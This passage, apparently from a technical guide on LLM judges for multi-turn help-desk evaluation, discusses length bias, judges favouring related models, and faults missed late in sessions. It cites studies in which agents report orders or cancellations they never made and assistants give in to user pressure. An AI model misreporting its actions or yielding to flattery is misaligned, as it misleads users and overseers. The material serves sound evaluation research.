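| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 6 | 69% | 62% |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 25 | 84% | 64% |

Averaging the judge's scores over many turns reduces the noise but not the length bias. The average gap is no larger after 25 turns than after one, but it determines the session's result far more often, because there is less noise to mask it. If the turn scores are added instead of averaged, the gap also grows, from 0.2 to 5.

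The last column shows how much this depends on the turns being independent. If an assistant misdiagnoses the fault in its second reply, its later replies will probably score badly too, so additional turns provide less new information. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two turns, the longer assistant's win rate levels off at about 64%, no matter how long the session is.

The same arithmetic applies across sessions, where independence is a safer assumption. With 100 independent one-turn comparisons, the assistant with longer replies would have the higher average score 98% of the time. The help desk plans to judge thousands of sessions, so if its two versions were equally good, even a small bias would almost certainly put the one with longer replies ahead. Simulating more sessions would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove the bias.

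Bias could also build up through the text the judge reads. If π₀ writes 60 words per reply and π₁ writes 150, a judge grading the sixth reply has already read 300 words from π₀ or 750 from π₁. The longer history might make π₁ seem more thorough and raise its next score, or it might hide an early mistake. It might also count against π₁ if the judge notices repetition. Du and colleagues measured how much new information a reply contains for its length, and found that it fell between the first and third turns for all ten models they tested and for human speakers.

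The simulated user may add to the effect. A real customer reading on a phone may skim a 150-word reply and miss the question at the end, but a language model playing the customer will probably answer it. One of the psychologists who graded conversations for MindEval reported that they had to reread the AI's wordy turns several times to follow them. The psychologists also found that the simulated patients shared information readily and accepted suggestions too easily. If long replies cause no confusion in simulation, π₁'s sessions will go better than they would with real customers. Correcting the judge can't fix this, because the judge would be accurately grading an unrealistic conversation.

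Researchers have measured preferences for longer replies and the falling information content of later replies, but none of these studies measured whether length bias grows with the number of turns. The growth in the table follows from the table's assumptions, and the effects of a long history and of a patient simulated user are inferences. MindEval's 40-turn result doesn't show whether the bias grows, because it covers changes in overall scores rather than changes in the gap between a wordy assistant and a brief one.

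The help desk could test this by taking logged sessions with π₀ and padding only the first reply, then the first three, then all six, without changing the customer's messages. Those messages would still make sense because the padding adds no content. If the judge's pass rate rises with each step, the bias is accumulating through the transcript. This test wouldn't detect an effect on the simulated user. To detect that, the team would have to run new simulations with a wordier version of the same assistant.

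### Estimating the result at equal length

The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model, one instruction at a time. A model could raise its win rate just by writing more. The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the two models' replies had been equally long. In simplified form, it works as follows:

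1. For each instruction x, record which reply the judge preferred and the difference in length, d (the model's reply minus the baseline's, on a standardized scale).
2. Fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences: log-odds of preferring the model = θ + φd + γₓ. Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, φ is the effect of length, and γₓ allows for the instruction.
3. Set d to 0 and use the fitted θ and γₓ to recompute the probability that the judge prefers the model on each instruction.
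4. Average these probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

As an invented example, suppose the help desk fits this model to comparisons between π₁ and π₀ and gets θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.4. For simplicity, suppose also that every γₓ is 0 and every reply from π₁ is longer by d = 1. The log-odds are 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so π₁'s raw win rate is 62%. With d set to 0, the log-odds are 0.1 and the win rate is 52%, so most of π₁'s apparent lead was associated with length.

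*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, reports that length control raised the rank correlation of AlpacaEval's leaderboard with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on user votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the correction mostly removed something users didn't value, at least across many models and single instructions.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* applies a similar idea to reward models, which are trained to score each reply. It averages the scores of replies of similar length to estimate how the average changes with length, treats that change as bias, and subtracts it. Across 33 reward models, this raised performance on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better reply, by an average of 3.11 points.

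For whole sessions, the team has to decide how to measure length. π₁ asks more questions, so its sessions have more turns. If the regression uses total words, setting d to 0 compares π₁ with π₀ as though the extra questions had added no words, which may remove the benefit of asking them. Words per reply is a better measure because it captures padding without penalizing additional turns. If π₁'s replies are longer in nearly every pair, though, the data contain hardly any comparisons near d = 0, and the corrected win rate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve.

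### When the extra length is useful

Length control can remove credit for real quality. Suppose π₁ tells customers to write down their broadband password before they reset the router. The warning adds about 15 words and saves some customers a second call. The regression data record only that the judge preferred a longer reply, so the regression can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of its length. If useful additions usually make replies longer, φ absorbs part of their value, and setting d to 0 removes it.

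*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) gives this objection some empirical support. It divides the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in a reply, which does depend on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected judges' preferences through information mass. That extra information isn't padding, though a customer may not want it.

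The paper's own remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares the tested model's reply with a reference reply in the same length range. This avoids assuming a formula for the effect of length, but it still ignores any advantage that π₁ gets from writing more, since every comparison is with a reply of similar length. It is also harder to apply to sessions, which differ in their number of turns as well as their wording. If the team kept only sessions of similar length, it could lose those in which π₁'s questions changed the conversation most.

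A better approach is to separate necessary length from excess. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 simple prompts, meaning the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They then measured

excess length = max(0, length of the reply − length of the minimal answer).

If a user writes only "it doesn't work", for example, the minimal answer is a short request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues found that the median excess over the minimal answer varied by a factor of ten or more across 76 models. They measured assistants rather than judges, but the help desk could write minimal answers for its most common faults and use excess length as d in the regression, so that the correction doesn't penalize necessary steps. This is practical for routine faults but much less so for a long, unusual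 session, where people may disagree about what was necessary.

### Asking for brevity

The team can also prompt the assistant to write shorter replies or prompt the judge to penalize long ones. Pombal and colleagues tried both. They first told the judge to lower its scores if more than 10% of the therapist's turns exceeded four sentences. The average score across the 12 therapist models fell from 3.21 to 2.78, but the top four stayed in the same order. They then kept the judge's new prompt and also told the therapists to write briefly. The average rose to 3.31, and the order changed. GLM-4.6 fell from second place to seventh. Qwen3-4B stayed last, but its score rose to 2.88, from 2.16 in the original setup.

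Both instructions change what the evaluation measures. The instruction to the judge replaces an unknown preference about length with a chosen one, which is reasonable if the company knows that its customers dislike long replies. The instruction to the assistant to be brief creates a different policy, which makes sense if the company plans to keep the instruction after release. If the help desk evaluates a brief version of π₁ and then releases the wordy one, its estimate doesn't apply to the assistant that customers will use.

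### Letting outcomes decide what length is worth

Calibration, which uses labelled examples to convert judge scores into expected outcomes, can include length as an input. It then estimates the outcome of a session with a given score and length, whereas length control estimates what the judge would prefer if lengths were equal. If long replies help customers, calibration still gives them credit for it. If the judge merely likes long replies, the same high score will predict a worse outcome for a long reply than for a short one.

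Landesberg and Narayan tested this on five policies answering 4,961 single-turn prompts. Adding response length to the calibration raised the share of policy pairs it ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in its estimates of how good each policy was rose slightly, from 0.0223 to 0.0256 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so if GPT-5 also favours long replies, the calibration would reproduce that preference.

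The help desk's solved mark is a better label because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. For a candidate that may be longer for good reasons, calibration with length as an input is the most defensible of these corrections. A length-controlled win rate is still a useful check. If a lead disappears at equal length, the team should read what the extra words contain. But π₀'s log may have too few replies as long as π₁'s for the calibration to learn how good such replies are, so the team also needs some labelled sessions with π₁.

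## Self-preference: judges that favour their own or related models

Self-preference is the credit a judge gives to its own text, or a related model's, beyond what the quality of the text justifies. Models usually count as related if they belong to the same family, such as the GPT or Claude models. Suppose the help desk's new version, π₁, runs on a model from the same developer as the judge, while the old version ran on a competitor's. If the judge passes more of π₁'s sessions, π₁ may be better, or the judge may be favouring a related model.

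A judge can prefer its own answers without being biased, because they may be better. If a model's answers are better than a rival's on 80% of questions, a fair judge will choose them 80% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the gap between how often a judge votes for its own answer and how often that answer is better. But this gap can also appear when a judge can't tell which answer is better. If its own answers are better on only 30% of questions and it votes at random, it will choose them 50% of the time, which looks like 20 points of self-preference even though it favours neither model.

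### Ability, leniency and extra credit

The usual approach treats a score as a sum:

score = assistant's ability + judge's leniency + extra credit if the two are related

The invented scores below come from two judges, each related to one of the two assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge related to A | 74 | 60 |
| Judge related to B | 75 | 69 |

The judge related to A puts A 14 points ahead, but that judge's scores alone can't show how much of the lead is due to ability. The judge related to B puts A only 6 points ahead. A lenient judge raises both scores equally, so leniency can't explain the difference. If the sum above is right, the 8-point difference is the total extra credit that the two judges give their relatives.

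The table doesn't show how those 8 points divide between the two judges. If each judge adds 4 points to the assistant it is related to, A is 10 points better, but if the judge related to A adds all 8, A is only 6 points better. To find out, the company needs a measure of quality that favours neither assistant, such as human ratings or a third judge unrelated to both.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities. The same nine models then judged the answers. In simplified form, the analysis fits

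judge's score = leniency + β × (human score) + γ × (own text) + λ × (same family) + error,

where "own text" and "same family" are 1 if true and 0 if not. β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is the extra credit for its own text, and λ is the extra credit for its relatives' text. If the human ratings miss real differences in quality, the analysis can mistake those differences for self-preference.

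A common shortcut for measuring self-preference is to compare a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in answer quality can badly distort this measure. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge disfavoured its own by 0.4, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families tested and Yi's were the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points of extra support from their own family's judge.

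### Results that point both ways

Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models, all released in 2024, compare one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. All four families favoured their relatives, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. Adding human preferences to the analysis did not reduce the effect. However, the judges were unreliable, picking a different winner in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

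Spiliopoulou and colleagues found more variation among the judges they tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own text, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The overrating was small, about 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, but the gap between the leading models was about the same size.

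Roytburg and colleagues argue that earlier studies of self-preference mostly measured judges' confusion. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, authorship can't be the reason. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

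About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the excess preference of Qwen 2.5 judges for their own wrong answers rose from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest. The figure for the largest is based on only 50 wrong answers, compared with 173 for the smallest, but the pattern suggests that a more capable judge may not be fairer.

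The best evidence on self-preference in long conversations is a null result from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. Three judges from different model families graded most of the responses, and their scores for one Qwen configuration show why a judge's leniency matters.

| Judge | Average score for all 22 configurations | Score for Qwen 3.6 Plus with reasoning | Difference |
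|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0 | 58.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 63.8 | 60.6 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 60.1 | 57.3 | −2.8 |

The Qwen judge scored its related model higher than the other two judges did, but it also gave high scores to all the other models. Relative to each judge's own average, its score for the related model was the lowest of the three. After adjusting for judge leniency and model ability across all the configurations, Ye and colleagues estimated that judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

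The type of question may explain the small effect. The judges gave yes/no verdicts on specific requirements, with notes on what counted as meeting them, so taste had little influence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found comparatively low bias on items about following instructions, which are easier to verify, in HealthBench, a test of health advice. On the same test, one small Gemma judge overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. But judges can still favour themselves on verifiable questions. The large Qwen judges favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU, and in *Play Favorites*, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves more on logical correctness than on most other qualities.

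### Why a judge might favour its relatives

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference in models that judged news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control, the preference reversed. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of being the better one, compared with about 67% for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgment.

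A judge may still react to being told who wrote something. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models make selections with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had actually made it. The help desk should therefore remove model and developer names from its transcripts.

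Another explanation is that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict. In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked self-preference to low perplexity, which means that a model assigns the text a high probability. Awuni and colleagues found the same pattern within model families. Judges gave each token (a word or part of one) in a related model's answer about twice the probability of a token in an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family effect fell by 61%.

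That doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Good writing may be easier to predict, and the researchers measured probability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. They did not run a direct test, which would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Shared training data could make a model's text familiar to a judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that related models may evaluate text in similar ways because they share data or architecture. The evidence is indirect, since they didn't vary the training data, and the Llama and Mistral judges they tested showed no family preference. A developer's name may be a poor guide to which models are related. If the help desk trained π₁ on example conversations written by the judge's model, π₁ and the judge could share habits even if π₁ is based on another developer's model.

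### Swapping the writer and the judge

Tang and colleagues tested for self-preference in multi-turn conversations by changing which model wrote the conversations for RankJudge, their benchmark of conversations with planted flaws. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges when it wrote the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98), and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times.

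Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a more natural reading is that a judge is better at finding flaws in conversations it wrote itself. The same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so no judge was choosing between its own text and a rival's, and extra credit for its own style would raise both and largely cancel. The exact ranks are uncertain, because the second set had only 107 usable pairs and the judges ranked third to seventh in the original test were within 53 Elo points of one another. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if only the two judges that wrote the conversations moved this much, each in the expected direction. If the help desk tests its judge on synthetic conversations, a different model should write them.

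Pombal and colleagues varied the judge in MindEval, the test of language models as therapists. GPT-5 ranked itself an average of 1.58 places higher among the 12 therapists than the default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself 0.36 places lower than Claude did. The overall order changed little. Compared with Claude, GPT-5 reversed the order of only 6 of the 66 pairs of therapists, and Gemini reversed 9.

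This role swap shows that the judges disagree, but not which one is wrong. GPT-5 may have overrated itself, or Claude may have underrated GPT-5. Gemini's result is also weaker evidence against self-preference than it appears, because Claude had already ranked Gemini first, which left it less room to rise.

### One family as user, assistant and judge

In simulated therapy sessions, models from one family can serve as patient, therapist and judge. *MindEval*'s default setup used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the patient and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the judge and one of the therapists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third as a therapist, but it might have ranked lower with an unrelated patient and judge. The psychologists who checked the judge couldn't have detected a bias towards Claude therapists, because they graded sessions from only three therapists, none of which was a Claude model.

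Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueForge*, used GPT-4o mini as the chatbot and GPT-4o as both the main judge and one of the simulated users. Aware of the risk of self-preference, they repeated the judging with Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and report that their measures were robust to the change. This tested the choice of judge, but the conversations still came from the original models.

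A simulated user that runs on a model related to π₁ could make the conversation easier for π₁. It might understand π₁'s phrasing, supply the fact π₁ needs and accept a fix that a real customer would question. The judge would then read a transcript in which both speakers write in a style familiar to it. Replacing the judge would remove its favouritism towards π₁, but the conversation would still be unusually smooth.

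The help desk can separate the two effects by running the same scenarios with two simulated users and having two judges score every session. The invented figures below are π₁'s lead over π₀ in percentage points.

| Simulated user | Judge related to π₁ | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Related to π₁ | 9 | 5 |
| Unrelated | 6 | 2 |

Changing the judge reduces the lead by 4 points, and changing the user reduces it by 3. The replacements should also be unrelated to π₀, or they could bias the comparison the other way. *MindEval* comes closest to this design, but Pombal and colleagues changed only one role at a time. When GPT-5 played the patient and Claude still judged, 9 of the 66 pairs of therapists changed order, the same number as with Gemini as the judge.

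If π₀ and π₁ run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, most of the extra credit should cancel when the team compares them. The extra credit would still inflate the estimate of how many problems each solves.

### Other judges, panels and people

The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to either policy, provided it is good enough at the task. Asking a related judge to reason step by step is a poor substitute, because Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

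A panel of judges dilutes the bias. If one of three judges gives its relative 6 extra points and the other two are neutral, the panel's average is only 2 points too high. But the choice of judges can still change the result of a close comparison. Awuni and colleagues used a reference panel with one judge from each of their four families. Panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates disagreed with this reference panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Including a relative of each candidate doesn't reliably cancel the bias, because the extra support varied from 3.4 to 8.4 points in their experiment.

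Judges from different families may also make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors all have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, averaging them reduces noise only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Awuni and colleagues cite, makes this case against relying on panels. More judges also can't remove an error they all share, such as a liking for warm replies. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, two judges grading the same item gave the same verdict 94% of the time on average, which is good evidence of consistency but would look the same if they shared a blind spot.

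Human labels can expose errors that judges share. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose using them to estimate how much extra credit a judge gives its own or related models, then subtracting that amount from the scores. The help desk can make a similar correction without knowing why the judge is biased. If people grade a sample of sessions from both versions and the judge overrates π₁ more than it overrates π₀, the difference is the part of π₁'s lead that comes from the judge. An unrelated judge's verdicts on the same sessions would help the team tell whether the cause is self-preference or something both judges reward, such as length.

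## Errors made late or spread across turns

A judge that favours neither version can still pass a bad session because it misses the fault. Faults are easier to miss in a session than in a single reply, since they may come after several good replies or lie in a conflict between two replies that each look fine on their own.

### Three kinds of failure

Some errors come late in a conversation. Suppose a help-desk assistant gives five good replies, tracing a slow connection to a worn-out router. In the sixth, it quotes £40 for a replacement, although the price list it just looked up shows £60. A judge needs only that reply and the price list to spot the mistake.

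Other errors become visible only when a reader compares turns. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a test of a coffee company's ordering assistant in which the customer has dairy items in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and adds "go ahead and confirm anyway". A reply that confirms the order is polite and does what the customer asked, so it looks wrong only when the reader checks the cart against the allergy. The assistant should at least say which items contain dairy before it places the order, even though "anyway" could mean that the customer has accepted the risk.

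An early error can also have no visible effect until much later. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives an example in which a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The assistant may then ask several sensible questions before proposing an afternoon flight, which the traveller rejects. The rejection shows that something went wrong but not where. A judge that reads only the transcript can't see the assistant's internal record, so it may blame the proposal rather than the misreading.

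### Why a judge might miss them

Language models can find text in a long record very reliably when they know what to look for, so distance alone may not explain why judges miss errors that depend on a fact thousands of words back. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested whether models could locate quoted passages in House and Senate transcripts. Accuracy was 99% for passages in the first third of a transcript, 95.4% in the middle third and 97.0% in the last third. A judge has a harder job because it must also work out which earlier details matter, such as an allergy mentioned in passing.

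A judge might also form a good impression from early turns and keep it despite a later mistake. The closest evidence is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), in which judges graded an answer either on its own or with a low score from an earlier round attached. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. The experiment didn't vary the quality of early turns, so it supports the idea only by analogy. Still, a team that grades turns in sequence would be wise to hide the earlier grades from the judge.

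A judge that sees only one reply at a time can't catch errors that are apparent only from earlier turns. For example, if a customer mentions an allergy and the chatbot later confirms a coffee order that conflicts with it, the judge can't detect the mistake from the confirmation alone. Even if the judge sees the history and marks the reply down, averaging the turn scores can hide one bad reply among several good ones.

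A judge may also detect a fault but be unable to record it because the rubric has no category for it. This was much of the problem with the coffee company's judge.

### An ordering assistant and its judge

The assistant searches a menu, fills a cart and places an order once the customer confirms. A script generated test sessions of five to nine user turns in English and Mandarin, covering 34 kinds of scenario such as large group orders and cancellations. A judge passed or failed each session on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate then passed or failed the session.

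People read the full transcripts and the assistant's tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch they found nine patterns, and the automatic system had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 sessions they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had failed none of the sessions. In another batch, run after some fixes, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second, sceptical check confirmed 85 of them. Several were old faults that had returned without the gate catching them. The title's "one in five" is a pooled estimate of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues offer only as a rough guide.

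The judge reportedly did worse when recognising a fault required more of the conversation. Its performance is given as labels such as "medium" and "very low", not measured rates. It did moderately well on an invented statistic and on a reply in the wrong language, poorly on cart items that nobody had ordered, and almost never caught faults that ran through the whole session. In one such case, a customer received a total, asked two questions about caffeine and strength, and then wrote "just confirm my order", referring to a proposal three turns back. The judge also did poorly on wrong prices, which appear in a single reply but have to match the cart, so access to the right evidence may matter as much as the number of turns.

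The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 sessions, but the gate did not use its notes or scores. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as about order confirmation or the cart, and the judge had filed 113 of those under brand voice. The rubric had no category for keeping track of the order, respecting safeguards, recovering from problems or safety, which together accounted for 15 of the 30 patterns that people had found. The gate failed a session only if the assistant crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, and it passed all 220. In an earlier set of 381 sessions, it failed 121, all because the assistant had not responded.

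The 0 out of 23 is therefore poor evidence about what language models can detect, because a perfect judge connected to that gate would also have scored zero. The 2 out of 9 is also hard to interpret, because its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55% and the session numbers of the two batches overlap. Since the gate failed nothing in the larger batch, something else presumably caught the two patterns, perhaps the system's separate log of low scores.

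It is also unclear how many of the judge's notes were right. The judge wrote notes on 57% of sessions, so a gate that acted on every note would have blocked more than half. Two people independently read a sample of 80 test sessions without seeing the judge's output, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Unless those sessions differed greatly from the ones the judge read, or both people missed most of the defects, many of the notes were false alarms.

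These results come from one company's assistant and one judge, on scenarios that over-represent faults spread across turns. The study's firmest lesson is that a team should check that a fault the judge reports can change the decision to release.

### Does it matter where the error falls?

No published experiment appears to have placed the same error early and late in a conversation and compared how often judges catch it. RankJudge labels the turn that contains each planted flaw, which would allow this comparison, but its appendix breaks difficulty down by type of flaw and by user behaviour, not by turn. The appendix suggests that faults spread across turns aren't always the hardest to detect, since self-contradictions and forgotten instructions were of middling difficulty for the judges.

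The closest evidence on how an error's position affects judging comes from runs already known to have failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could identify the decisive step in 39 failed airline-service runs. The reference answer was the step where the agent gave up, on average 87% of the way through the run. GPT-4o identified it in all seven runs of five steps or fewer. In the 32 longer runs, it chose the correct step 6 times and one of the first two steps 18 times.

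GPT-4o's apparent bias towards early turns may just come from an unclear prompt. The prompt didn't explain that the "decisive step" meant the point of giving up, and GPT-4o seems to have looked for the root cause instead. With a changed prompt, another judge's average choice on these runs moved from 28% to 73% of the way through, and its accuracy roughly doubled, but it was still less accurate than always picking the last step.

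Judges can find late errors when the rubric describes them. *FIGS* (2026) tests whether assistants give in to flattery and pressure over five user turns. Of the failures its judge found, 6% were in the first reply and around 60% were in the last two, compared with 20% and 40% if they were evenly spread. Failures become more common as the pressure builds, so these figures don't measure what share of errors the judge missed at each turn.

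For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted breaches of company guidelines in 318 service dialogues that averaged 16.6 turns. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the offending turns, depending on the industry, but got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of dialogues. The every-turn measure is strict, because the judge also had to name the guideline that applied at each turn. The researchers kept only breaches that another judge missed, so ordinary ones may be easier to catch.

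A judge can miss an error even in the last thing it reads. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a model with 14 billion parameters checked runs of a simulated support desk step by step. It caught all 200 planted faults that left the final reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. In another 50 runs, the final reply ended with an invented statement, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record, and the judge caught only 9 of these. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented statement in its explanation and accepted it.

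The invented statements always came in the final reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the type of error. Wording also mattered a great deal. The judge caught an apology offering a voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs.

### Planting errors to test a judge

The help desk can measure the effect of position on its own judge by planting errors in good sessions:

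1. Collect about 100 sessions that people have read closely and found sound.
2. Write a fault that would fit at any turn, such as a promise of a £10 credit that the assistant never applied. Make three copies of each session, with the promise in the second, fourth or sixth reply, and change nothing else.
3. Write a fault that depends on two turns. For example, a customer says they will be out on Thursday and the assistant later books an engineer for Thursday. Keep the booking in the same turn and move the customer's remark, so that only the distance changes.
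4. Add similar sessions without a fault, such as one in which the customer says that their plans have changed and Thursday now suits them.
5. Shuffle all the copies and originals, and run the judge exactly as the team plans to use it.

Mohammadi recommends scoring such a test by what he calls paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The subtraction matters because a judge can appear to catch faults that don't show in the text it is given. When Mohammadi showed the judge only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, even though the faults had not changed the reply. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so Δ was zero.

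In an invented example, the help desk's judge flags 70 of 100 sessions with the false promise in the second reply, 55 of 100 with it in the sixth, and 20 of the 100 originals. Δ is therefore 0.50 for the early promise and 0.35 for the late one. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 15-point gap has a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points, so a smaller test might not detect it. The team should also use several wordings of each fault, given what happened with the voucher.

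The harmless versions in step 4 follow the design of *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for detecting when people contradict themselves. One of its characters says she would never move back to Europe and, thirteen sessions later, is applying for jobs in Stockholm. *TWIST* pairs each such reversal with a similar passage that contains no contradiction, such as an openly acknowledged change of mind. A detector that flags every mention of Sweden would catch this reversal but fail the paired test, because it would also flag the harmless passage.

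A hidden misreading has to affect the rest of the session, so editing one reply is not enough to create it. Yang and colleagues gave the assistant a corrupted set of guidelines and let it talk to a simulated user, so both sides responded to the errors as they arose. The help desk could similarly change a fact in the assistant's record, such as which device is slow, and then let the session continue.

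Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In a rerun, Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a language model ran the support desk, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 sessions, and the judge caught only 6 of those. In the sessions the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written as though the matter were settled. The help desk should therefore add real failures from its human reviews to the test.

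### Comparing the remedies

Adding categories to the rubric takes the least effort. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tried three judge prompts on reasoning with known errors, and detection of omissions ranged from 31% to 90% depending on the prompt. One prompt told the judge to check for a missing premise. A check this specific helps only if the team already suspects the fault, and a broader checklist may help less. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared a general instruction, a step-by-step check and a clinical safety checklist. When the judge saw the same evidence, changing the instruction moved Δ by at most 0.10.

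Categories also don't help if the judge notices a fault and excuses it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations in which judges had called a run safe, and in 9 of them the judge acknowledged that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record. One possible fix, which needs testing, is to have the judge only list contradictions and have code fail any session whose list contains a serious one.

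Checking each claim against earlier turns addresses contradictions more directly. *VISTA* (2025) breaks replies into claims and verifies each one. On 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without, giving it the earlier dialogue raised its F1 score by 9.3 to 61.2 points, depending on the model. It then beat a plain judge with four of five models. But with GPT-5, the plain judge scored 89.1 and *VISTA* 86.1, so a team with a strong judge may gain nothing from the extra steps.

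Explicit state tracking keeps a running record of what the session has established. *SKG-Eval* (2026) stores claims in a graph and retrieves old ones however long the session gets. It filters out changes that the user intended before it looks for contradictions, so it wouldn't treat a rescheduled appointment as an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the judge can look up the cart, the open proposal and any declared allergies at each turn. They haven't tested it, but it would give a judge the facts needed in the dairy case.

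A record of state is most useful for finding hidden misreadings. Morosini and colleagues propose Loci, a method that requires the assistant to store each inference as an explicit constraint. After the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how likely each constraint is to have ruled out what the user wanted. In controlled tests at the highest error rate, it ranked a wrong constraint first in 74.4% of failed sessions, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. Morosini and colleagues designed Loci to repair conversations in progress, but evaluators could use the same scores to judge which turn caused a failure.

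Code is the most dependable way to check a requirement that a rule can express. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 runs of an agent that works with simulated patient records. The study then compared a rule-based checker with the majority verdict of six judges, who saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the system's responses.

| Planted error | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
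| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Ignored a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Reported an order it never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported a value | 70% | 35% |
| Used the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Used the wrong test, drug or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors, including two types not listed | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%, because each caught much of what the other missed. Code that checks only the end result can still miss skipped steps. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs that had skipped a laboratory check, because skipping it didn't change the final order.

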